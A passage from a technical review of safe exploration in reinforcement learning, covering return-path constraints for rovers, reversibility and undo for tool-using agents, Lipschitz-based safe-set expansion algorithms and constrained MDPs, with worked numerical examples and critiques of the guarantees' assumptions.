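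The abstract describes TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. But the theorem assumes that the agent starts in a set of states that are all reachable from one another, and in the multichain version this set includes every state the agent can reach. A pit that the rover can fall into violates this assumption. To cover pits, researchers have to add something, such as a mentor or a rule that keeps the agent where it has a way back.

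### Starting afresh

Fruit and colleagues note that problems divided into episodes satisfy their starting assumption, because something resets the agent to a starting state after each episode. If somebody brings the rover back to its landing site every 1,000 steps, it loses at most 1,000 units each time it falls into the pit. This is why Plaut and colleagues group periodic resets with communicating MDPs.

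A reset is a recovery that comes from outside the agent. In a simulator, it takes almost no effort. In medicine, where Dann and colleagues treat each patient as an episode, the next patient gives the algorithm a fresh start, but the previous patient may have died. A regret bound allows the worst errors to recur forever. Dann and colleagues propose a Uniform-PAC bound instead, which limits the number of errors of every size at once but still permits a finite number of the worst ones.

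Scoring each episode separately can also hide how much an agent loses when it is destroyed. In an example from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but only if every trip starts with a working robot. If a destroyed robot is not replaced, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

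### One long life or many copies

Baumann and colleagues focus mainly on another meaning of "ergodic". A reward process is ergodic in this sense if one agent's average over a very long life equals the average over many copies of the agent at a single moment. Designers usually train agents to maximize expected reward, which is an average over copies, but someone who owns one robot cares what happens to that robot.

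In their main example, an agent starts with 100 and bets everything on a fair coin, round after round. Heads increases its wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. Averaged over many copies of the agent, wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical agent loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average over copies is about 13,000, but the median copy has about 0.5, and only 14% of copies have more than they started with.

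Betting less turns the typical loss into a gain. If the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth each time, a head and a tail together multiply its wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125. The median after 100 rounds is then about 186, although the average over copies is only about 346. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, lost more slowly than one that always bets everything, but still finished below 100. Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies that do produce winning policies, such as training the agent on its long-run growth rate. So far, researchers have tried these only in fairly simple environments.

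An agent can be unsafe even when the two averages agree. Baumann and colleagues proved that in a finite MDP the averages agree in the long run if the agent's policy always leads eventually to the same set of recurring states, without a fixed cycle. The agent could be destroyed in all of those states. For example, if every copy of the delivery robot always takes the direct route, every copy is eventually destroyed, and both long-run averages are zero.

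The gamble also has no finite diameter, even though no single loss is final. An agent whose wealth has fallen to 0.5 can switch to betting a quarter of its wealth, and will typically need about 850 rounds to get back to 100. From 0.005, it will need about 1,600. Since wealth can fall arbitrarily close to zero, no finite D bounds the recovery time from every level of wealth.

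## Can an agent explore only where it can find its way back?

Even in an environment with traps, an agent can explore safely if it goes only where it can return from. Skiers do this when they avoid valleys that have no lift. A novice flying a model helicopter does it by staying low enough to land safely if the motor is shut off. Moldovan and Abbeel, who give both examples, turned the idea into a constraint that designers can add to optimistic explorers such as R-max.

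### Ready for recall

The agent starts from a home state and follows an outbound policy. At some moment T its operators recall it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level δ if one return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. The user chooses δ and normally sets it below 1, because a physical system almost always has a tiny chance of breaking.

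The agent doesn't know its environment, so it averages this probability over its belief β, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The condition is that some return policy π_back exists for which

E_β[ Pr(π_back reaches home from wherever π_out has got to at time T) ] ≥ δ.

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example to each of three simpler definitions of safety. One of these, labeling every state safe or unsafe and keeping the agent out of the unsafe ones, fails in a small MDP where two policies pass through the same state. One policy alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8, while the other repeats a third action and ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. The danger depends on what the agent does in the shared state and how often, so neither the state nor the move into it is safe or unsafe in itself.

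The definition requires a single return policy that works across the whole belief, because an agent can know that a way home exists without knowing which way it is. Suppose the rover can drop into a basin with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and its two equally likely maps differ on which is which. Both maps show a route home, so the rover can be certain that there is one, but it has only an even chance of picking it.

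The agent also can't safely plan with the average of the environments it considers possible, because the average can overstate its chance of getting back. Suppose a rover's way home includes a climb past a square of unknown height, and it can make the climb at four of the square's five equally likely heights. Its true chance of getting home is 0.8, because the height is fixed and if the first attempt fails, so will all the others. In the average model, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so a rover that keeps trying eventually succeeds, and its calculated chance of return is 1.

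### A stricter test that a computer can run

Checking the exact condition is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof uses a map built from a logic puzzle called 3SAT, in which the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a long formula. Each variable's value determines whether certain moves on the map succeed, and the agent considers every assignment equally likely. A way home exists only under assignments that satisfy the formula. The agent would therefore have to solve the puzzle to find out whether one simple trip has any chance of a return.

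Moldovan and Abbeel get around this with a stricter condition that is easy to check. They plan with the average model after all, but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. If P is the unknown probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p is its average under the belief, the penalty is the size of

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β[ min(0, P − p) ].

The penalized estimate provably never exceeds the true chance of return. An exact correction would multiply each deviation P − p by the chance of returning from s′. Those chances are unknown, but they lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, they are 1 wherever the deviation is negative and 0 wherever it is positive. Only the negative deviations then remain, and their sum is σ.

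For the climb, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts under the average model is 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.6. This is cautious, since the true value is 0.8, but it makes the risk of failure look twice as high as it is. A rover that requires at least 0.7 would refuse the trip even though the trip meets that requirement.

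Planning now takes two steps. The agent first finds the return policy with the best penalized chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the average of those chances, minus the penalties for the outbound moves, at or above δ. Standard methods such as linear programming solve both problems efficiently. The agent plans again after every step, so it may later accept a move that it rejected for lack of a known way back, once it has seen more of the map.

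### On a grid and on Mars

The first experiments used grids of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could see the heights of neighbouring squares, and it could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. Agents with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than agents without it, because those without it could fall into holes they couldn't climb out of.

The second set simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so many descents were one-way. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

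| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 level to the average model, without the penalty, did as badly. At a level of 1.0 the rover could not explore at all. Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. The table covers only one area, so we can't estimate from it how often a rover set to 0.70 would be lost.

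Planning a step took only about 6 seconds at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

### What the agent must already believe

The Mars rover can judge a slope before driving down it because it already knows how heights determine its possible moves and has only the heights left to learn. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that the method assumes a known function from the visible features of a state to what actions will do there. If nothing visible from outside a state were informative about it, the agent could learn about a trap only by entering it.

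At the fork, if the rover considers the two grounds equally likely, neither track meets a safety level above 0.5, so it stays at home and earns nothing. A rover that is 99% sure the left track is safe will take it at a safety level of 0.98, even if the track is actually unsafe. The guarantee is an average over the rover's belief, so it holds in the real world only as far as that belief is accurate. A model based only on slope would have assigned a probability near 1 to Spirit returning from the crusted sand that trapped it, however precisely the rover had measured the heights.

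The safety level also applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. The published algorithm treats the agent's current position as home each time it plans. Once the rover has gone down a one-way slope at an acceptable risk, the bottom becomes its new home, and the algorithm no longer requires a way back to the old one. If 100 moves each carried the full 2% risk allowed, independently of one another, the rover would have only about a 13% chance of being able to return from all of them.

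The recall time matters too. In the Mars experiment it was random, with an average of 1,000 steps, so a plan certain to end in a pit after 4,000 steps would still pass at 0.98, because recall would almost always come sooner. Replanning makes this less serious, since the rover would drop the plan as the pit got closer.

Later work kept the return condition but changed what the agent must know. For example, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* avoids actions that would leave the agent stuck.

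### Learning what cannot be undone

Some researchers tried to do without a model and have the agent learn from experience which actions it can reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to guess which of two observations came earlier, and treats a change as irreversible when the network is confident about the order. For example, if observations of a whole vase always come before observations of a broken one, breaking the vase is probably irreversible.

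They proved that the exact version of this score is at least half the probability that the agent, behaving as usual, gets back to where it was. A very low score therefore means that the agent rarely gets back, not that no policy could. In the puzzle game Sokoban, undoing one particular push against a wall takes at least 17 moves. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, the theorem guarantees only that such a push scores at least about 3 in 100 billion. A practical threshold may therefore reject many actions that an agent could undo if it tried. A lower threshold may let through actions that really are irreversible.

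The experiments still went well. In one, an agent had to cross a lawn without spoiling the grass, and it spoiled none at any point in training. But the network had already been trained on the behavior of an agent that moved at random, and moving at random spoils grass. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the same score to decide when a learning agent should roll back.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had people label states as recoverable or unrecoverable instead. Once a run reaches an unrecoverable state, every later state is also unrecoverable, so a person can find the first one in a long run by repeatedly halving the stretch left to search. In a maze, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. Simulated robots needed 80 resets when handling a mug and 124 when handling a peg, roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

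Xie and colleagues accept that the agent "will inevitably still visit irreversible states" while it explores. Their method reduces how often the agent needs rescuing, but it assumes that someone can rescue it. Neither project bounds the network's error in situations unlike those it was trained on, so neither offers a safety guarantee.

### Undo for software agents

For an agent built on a language model that calls tools such as "create file" or "send email", finding the way back means undoing what it has done to files, databases and accounts. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. The agent can always return its working memory to an earlier point, but the outside world is harder to restore. The paper sorts actions into four classes by how hard they are to undo.

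| Class of action | Example | Cost if it conflicts with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | None |
| Exactly undoable | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of the inverse action, usually small |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | A cost that no algorithm can avoid |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions |

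The last column is their main proposition, which follows directly from the definitions. In practice, intelligence doesn't help after an irreversible step, since even an excellent planner cannot unsend an email. Better tools help, as does leaving the irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues also infer that if a tenth of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a tenth of its actions on average will cause unavoidable losses. That would follow only if the agent used all its tools equally often. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for sending email might read 99 pages and send one email.

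In experiments with simulated tools, when the instructions changed during a run, the agent went back to just before the earliest conflicting action that it could not exactly undo. Its results averaged 3.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.17 for an agent that started over, but it threw away only 0.78 steps of work per run instead of 11.41. An agent that had the revised instructions from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither way of recovering fully made up for the late change.

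A gate can also check whether an action can be reversed before the agent takes it, much as the Mars rover does. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches a handwritten table for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one, and blocks the action if it finds none good enough. The researchers call the sequence a hypothesis, not a proof, that recovery would work. The gate raised average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area. In one test, a version with almost no reversing actions in its table blocked nearly every change, yet it improved scores about as much as the full version. In online retail, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. The study measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it gives little evidence that the search itself improves safety.

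### What did not come back

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested whether several undo commands restore everything. They count a restoration as exact only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Many ordinary procedures did not meet this standard.

| Attempted undo | Result |
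|---|---|
| Put back a saved copy of a file | Restored the original text, but erased edits that someone else had made since |
| Reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) in the version-control system Git, made during an unfinished merge | Restored the files, but lost the record that a merge was under way |
| Reverse a Git commit after a colleague had added another | Took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place |
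| Delete a database table that the agent had created | Restored the original state, but destroyed a row that someone else had added |
| Reopen a closed browser tab | Recovered unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and lost unsaved formatted text in all three |

The database case shows that returning home can itself do damage. The deletion left the database exactly as it had been before the agent acted, so the agent was home by Moldovan and Abbeel's definition. But when other people are also at work, restoring the old state can erase what they have done since. Safer procedures checked for later changes before undoing anything. One removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file alone when they were on the same line.

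Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results show that such failures happen, but not how often. They conclude that an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. A defensible claim needs the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested recovery procedure, protection for later work, and a boundary that excludes irreversible effects on the outside world.

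Even for a single tool, people can disagree about how much an agent can undo. The project's draft list marked 31 tools as restorable. Sufi reviewed them with AI assistance, kept that rating for only one, and moved the other 30 to a more serious class. Of all 148 tools Sufi rated, 67 received a more serious rating than in the draft and six received a milder one. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. This was one co-author's review, not an independent check, so it doesn't settle which ratings are right.

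### Beyond the reach of a rollback

A backup restores only what its owner controls. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person and then deletes the message from the server, the recipient may already have read, copied or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, makes the same point about payments and records in other organizations' systems, which the agent cannot simply undo because it does not own them. Of the 435 works the survey covers, only 27 provide any rollback mechanism.

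Rolling back the agent alone can make things worse. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no memory of paying and may pay again. Rollback can also be harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with others that have already built on them (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, 2026).

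An agent that must always be able to return to its home state could never send a message if that state included everything that other people know. Most messages are harmless, so designers have to allow some irreversible actions, but reversibility doesn't help them choose which ones. Reversible actions can also do harm, since a wrongly cancelled medical appointment may do damage before anyone rebooks it. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should never take an irreversible action without explicit authorization, and their gate also requires authorization for compensable and hard-to-reverse actions. When they replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, the gate would have stopped it for authorization 1,904 times.

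## How far can a known safe starting point be extended?

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needed a belief about ground it had not yet visited. An agent can form such a belief from nearby measurements if safety does not change too abruptly from place to place. It must start with a known safe set, the states or actions known to be safe before learning begins, which it then gradually expands. The resulting guarantees can cover every step of learning, but they depend on a limit on how abruptly safety can change, and the agent cannot establish that limit from its own measurements.

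### Growing the safe set

Suppose each place s has a safety value g(s), and the rover is safe wherever g(s) is at least a threshold h. The rover doesn't know g, but it can take noisy measurements of it. It does know a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast g can change: between two places a distance d apart, g differs by at most L·d. Expansion then repeats four steps:

1. Go to a place in the safe set and measure g there.
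2. Use all the measurements so far to compute a confidence interval for g at each place in the set.
3. Add a new place s if some place s′ already in the set has a lower bound l(s′) high enough that l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
4. Stop when no further measurement could enlarge the set.

If the threshold is 0, the constant is 2 per metre and the lower bound at the landing site is 1, a place at distance d counts as safe when 1 − 2d ≥ 0. The rover may therefore drive up to 0.5 metres. If the lower bound there is 0.6, it may drive another 0.3 metres. Its steps shrink as it approaches a hazard. For example, if g actually falls by 1 per metre and the measurements are exact, the ground becomes unsafe just beyond 1 metre. The rover advances 0.5 metres, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never reaches the 1-metre point.

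Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a short proof of safety by induction. The starting set is safe by assumption. Now suppose every place in the set so far is safe, and the rule adds s because of its neighbour s′. Then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds if the confidence interval contains the true value, and the third is the rule itself. So s is safe too, and this reasoning can fail only if an interval misses the true value. Murali and colleagues keep the chance of any such miss below δ by dividing δ among all the states. On a map of 1,600 squares with δ = 0.05, and with intervals for both safety and reward, each interval may miss with probability at most one in 64,000. That probability covers all time steps together, so the total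 probability of harm stays below 5% however long the rover drives.

The same assumption explains why the rover never crosses a gap to reach safe ground on the other side. If there is an unsafe place at distance D from s′, then g(s′) must be less than h + L·D, so a correct lower bound at s′ never certifies any place at distance D or more. For example, the rover might be on a narrow ridge with 3 metres of safe ground ahead, then a 1-metre-wide crevasse, then a safe plain. No number of measurements on the near side will certify the plain, even if the rover could easily jump across. On open ground, it might find a way round the crevasse.

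### Four algorithms

Researchers developed this idea in four algorithms between 2015 and 2020. Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* extended it to moving agents as SafeMDP. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) introduced GoOSE in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, and *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* introduced Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). All four algorithms need a safe start, and their guarantees hold with high probability.

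| Algorithm | What else the agent must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (2015) | How smoothly safety varies | No unsafe trial, and a near-best result among the choices it can certify |
| SafeMDP (2016) | The same, and exactly where each move leads | No unsafe state, and full exploration of the region it can safely reach and return from |
| GoOSE (2019) | The same as SafeOpt or SafeMDP, depending on the task | No unsafe action while it checks another learner's proposals |
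| ASE (2020) | Which actions do immediate harm, which actions behave alike, and the smallest probability any possible outcome can have | No harmful action ever, and all but a bounded number of steps near-optimal |

SafeOpt suits tasks such as tuning the controller of a flying robot, where the agent can try any certified setting at any time. A rover can't jump between arbitrary places on its map, so SafeMDP adds a place only if the rover can reach it in one move from the current set and return through certified places. A hollow with a level floor and steep sides would pass the safety test but fail the return test. Because the rover knows where its moves lead, it can check for a way back with an ordinary route search, which takes much less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

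SafeMDP gets its confidence intervals from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value at every place, including unmeasured ones, with a margin of uncertainty. The model relies on a kernel, a formula for how similar the values at two places should be. The theorem also requires a bound on the function's norm, a measure of roughness that depends on the kernel.

In the simulated test on Martian terrain, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach on a 120 by 70 metre map. A version without the return condition soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. Another version measured whatever was most uncertain, whether or not the result could enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

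Turchetta and colleagues objected that such methods map the whole safe region even when the task needs only a small part of it. Their algorithm, GoOSE, is an add-on to an ordinary learner that ignores safety. GoOSE keeps an optimistic set of actions that could still turn out to be safe, and the learner may propose only actions from that set. When the learner proposes an action that GoOSE has not yet certified as safe, GoOSE takes only measurements relevant to that action until it can certify the action or rule it out.

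ASE deals with a harder case, where actions have random results and the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The agent has a list of analogies between actions instead of a distance between places. The paper compares this to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. If the two ropes behave alike, the walker can learn everything about the high rope by practising on the low one.

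Practice on the low rope can rule out a fall from the high one if the walker knows τ, the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. Suppose τ is 5%, so that any possible outcome happens at least one time in 20 on average. If a fall from the low rope were possible, the walker would have at most a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 attempts without one. Suppose the walker has ruled out a fall there, and knows that the probabilities on the high rope differ by at most τ/4, or 1.25 percentage points. A fall from the high rope would then have a probability of at most 1.25%. Since every possible outcome has a probability of at least 5%, a fall from the high rope is impossible. Without a known τ, no number of successful crossings would rule out a rare fall.

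ASE also needs the strong assumption that every safe action at the edge of its set has a return path made up entirely of actions that closely resemble ones already in the set. Because ASE draws analogies between actions, the agent can cross gaps between safe areas. One of the two simulated test worlds had five islands of squares surrounded by danger, and the agent could jump between them to reach its goal. ASE never entered an unsafe state in either world, while the optimistic learner R-max entered an average of 5,016 in the island world and 542 in the other.

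### Work from 2026

Most recent papers try to reduce either what the agent has to know or how much it has to compute. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to robots whose moves have random results with known probabilities, such as a rover that may skid. The way back must then stay within safe states whichever possible result occurs.

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, with a weighted average of nearby measurements that takes constant time to update. On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, their rover finished exploring after 0.79 seconds of computing and violated no safety limit. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and violated one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states for the new method and 674 for the other, but the map has only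 1,600 squares, so the larger figure cannot be a count of places on it. The new method needs more measurements, and its uncertainty intervals never shrink below a fixed width.

#### Many models at once

Robots with continuous movements have infinitely many possible dynamics (rules for how actions change the state), and finding the worst case among them is usually intractable. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw a finite number M of complete models at random and accept a policy only if it is safe, with a small margin, under every one. If at least one sample is close enough to the truth, the policy is also safe in the real environment. To make that likely with probability 1 − δ, they need

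M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ))),

where k is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics depart from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 3 and φ generously set to zero, this means at least 268 samples for one state variable, about 24,000 for two and 1.6 trillion for six.

Vignola and colleagues accept that the number of samples needed can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice. They tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, using a group of neural networks in place of the sampled models. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its safety limit in three runs. Its input had 45 dimensions and the theorem does not cover the neural networks, so the experiment supports the method but not the guarantee.

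#### A cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, gives the agent a cost budget for each episode. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then handing over to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, an agent that has used 6 units of a budget of 10 hands over if the estimate for its next action is 5.

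SOOPER provably stays within budget in every episode with high probability, and its regret is sublinear in the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers possible, and that the Lipschitz constants and a norm bound are known. In five runs on a race car like the one above, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the limit.

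Both race-car papers define "safe" as keeping the expected cost of an episode within a budget, which is a weaker guarantee than SafeMDP's. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a car that crashes in one episode out of ten still meets the budget. Both theories also divide learning into episodes, so someone has to return the car to the start after each one.

#### The limit of expansion

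*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far safe exploration can expand in environments without randomness. The feasible zone is the set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever. With a better model, the agent can certify a larger zone, and data from that larger zone improve the model. Expansion stops at an equilibrium, where the agent can't certify a larger zone with its current model and data from the current zone can't improve the model.

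They also proved that an agent which has expanded as far as its model allows can go further only if it rules out some possible outcome outside the zone. Since all its data come from inside, it needs some assumption to draw conclusions about the outside. They assume a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and ASE uses analogies for the same purpose. The equilibrium may leave out large safe areas, and an agent would normally have to start again inside a disconnected safe region to explore it.

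Vignola and colleagues found a similar limit for policies. Their near-optimality guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, it may be safe to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, while every policy in between would cause a collision.

### Commit or abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, allow mistakes but limit their size, whereas safe expansion forbids every unsafe step. In each round the agent sees a situation, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits to a policy it already has. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The agent has no mentor. It knows only how noisy its observations are, that the policy does well in one familiar situation, and that the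 reward changes at a rate of at most L with distance from that situation.

Two theorems show when caution is necessary and when it is not enough. It is necessary when very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite. In that case, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

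Suppose instead that every situation lies at distance T, where T is the number of rounds. Committing either always earns 1 (the good world) or always earns 1 − L·T (the bad world), and the agent can find out which only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, committing once in the bad world loses 9,999 units, while never committing in the good world gives up 10,000. Averaged over the two worlds, the agent's expected regret is at least about 5,000 whatever it does. This is the same problem as the fork, with unfamiliar situations in place of the two tracks.

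The algorithm abstains when a situation is farther than about ln T from the familiar one. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there is harmful. With T = 10,000 rounds, the radius is about 9.2, so if L = 1, no commitment has an expected loss of much more than 9 units. The agent can recover from many losses of that size, but a loss of 10,000 would cancel everything it could gain.

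Liaw and Plaut proved that the expected regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the radius, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. Under a fixed distribution, the probability in the second term goes to zero as the radius grows.

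The guarantee takes many rounds to become useful, because an agent that always abstains loses at most T. Even when one number describes each situation and the constants are set to 1, the guarantee's first term falls below T only after more than 20 million rounds. With ten numbers, that term grows as T^(11/12), even ignoring the logarithms.

Independence is also a strong assumption for an agent that moves, such as a rover, because where it goes affects what it encounters next. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion, while a trap would ruin both.

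### Where does the constant come from?

Nearly all these guarantees need a limit on how abruptly things can change, and data alone cannot provide one. Suppose the rover has exact measurements of g at every whole metre along a line, and each of them is 1. The measurements fit a function that is 1 everywhere, but they also fit one that dips to −0.5 halfway between metres 6 and 7. With L = 2 and a threshold of 0, the rule certifies the entire line as safe, because 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 at each midpoint. But the second function falls by 1.5 in half a metre, so its true constant is at least 3. If g is that function, the rover drives into a pit that the rule certified as safe.

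The two functions give identical measurements, so no analysis of those measurements can tell them apart. Measuring every centimetre would rule out this pit but not a narrower one, and the rover can't safely take a measurement inside a pit. Two measurements a distance d apart that differ by more than L·d show that the constant L is too small, but no set of measurements can show that it is large enough. Murali and colleagues remark that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm bound, but an estimate from visited ground is only a minimum for unvisited ground. The constant has to come from another source, such as the physics of the soil or a survey.

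Choosing a very large constant L is safe but can stop the rover from exploring. With a lower bound of 1, raising L from 2 to 20 cuts the certified distance from 50 centimetres to 5. On a map with one-metre squares, the rover can't leave its landing square even with L = 2, because certifying the next square would require a lower bound of 2.

SafeMDP's Mars test ran into this problem. The model's settings were tuned for both safety and useful exploration, and moves were judged safe from the Gaussian process intervals alone, without the Lipschitz rule. These intervals were also much narrower than the theorem requires. If the norm bound and the measure of available information in the theorem's formula are both 1, and δ is 0.05, the interval at the first measurement extends about 90 standard deviations each way. The Mars test used about 1.4. According to the model, a move that only just passes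 the test with this narrower interval has about an 8% chance of being unsafe.

They explained that they were aiming for safety at each iteration, not over the whole run. The rover's clean record is therefore evidence that the tuned system works on that terrain, but it does not test the theorem. Similarly, Murali and colleagues used the same constant, 0.08, for real Martian slopes and randomly generated maps, so the absence of violations does not establish that 0.08 was a valid limit for the Martian terrain.

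In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Christian Fiedler and colleagues found that implementations of SafeOpt and related algorithms typically replace the interval width required by the theory with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee. They also identified the norm bound as a central obstacle to using these algorithms in the real world. Their alternative doesn't require a norm bound, but the user must still supply a Lipschitz constant.

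## What do a known safe policy and a bounded model error buy?

A designer who doesn't know how abruptly safety changes from place to place may still know one safe policy, or have a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error. Learning theorists have mostly assumed a known safe policy, while control engineers have mostly assumed a bounded model error. These assumptions lead to very different guarantees about any single run.

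### A budget for expected harm

Learning theorists usually express safety through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. Over an episode of H steps, the agent tries to

maximize E[r_1 + … + r_H] while keeping E[c_1 + … + c_H] ≤ τ,

where τ is the budget.

Suppose a rover's missions last 1,000 steps and the budget allows an average cost of 25 per mission. Each step costs 1 if the rover is overturned and a little if the ground is rough. A bumpy route might cost 20 on every mission. A smooth but steep route might cost nothing on 98 missions out of 100, with the rover overturning at the start of the other two, at a cost of 1,000 each. That also averages 20, so both routes meet the budget, and by this standard the better one is whichever earns more reward.

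Authors disagree about how strong a limit on expected cost is. Brunke and colleagues put it in the weakest of their three safety levels, together with penalties. Many learning theorists call the same limit "hard" if it holds in every episode. A footnote in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) explains that a round satisfies the constraint if its cost is low enough in expectation over the randomness of both the strategy and the cost.

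### Why the safe policy needs slack

Without prior knowledge, an agent can't keep even its average cost within a budget from the start. If the fatal track at the fork costs 1,000 and the safe one costs nothing, the rover's expected cost is at least 500 on one of the two grounds, far above the budget of 25. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both have sublinear regret and meet the constraint in every round with high probability. It credits this result to *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022).

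The usual remedy is to give the agent a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget. The gap between the budget and that cost is the policy's slack. If the budget is 25 and the policy's expected cost is 5, the agent has a slack of 20 to use for trying other things. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 is also safe, but it has no slack for this.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that uses the slack. It repeats the known policy until it has enough data for a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost to fall below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget (15 in the example). From then on, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. With high probability, no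 episode's expected cost exceeds the budget, and regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K divided by the slack.

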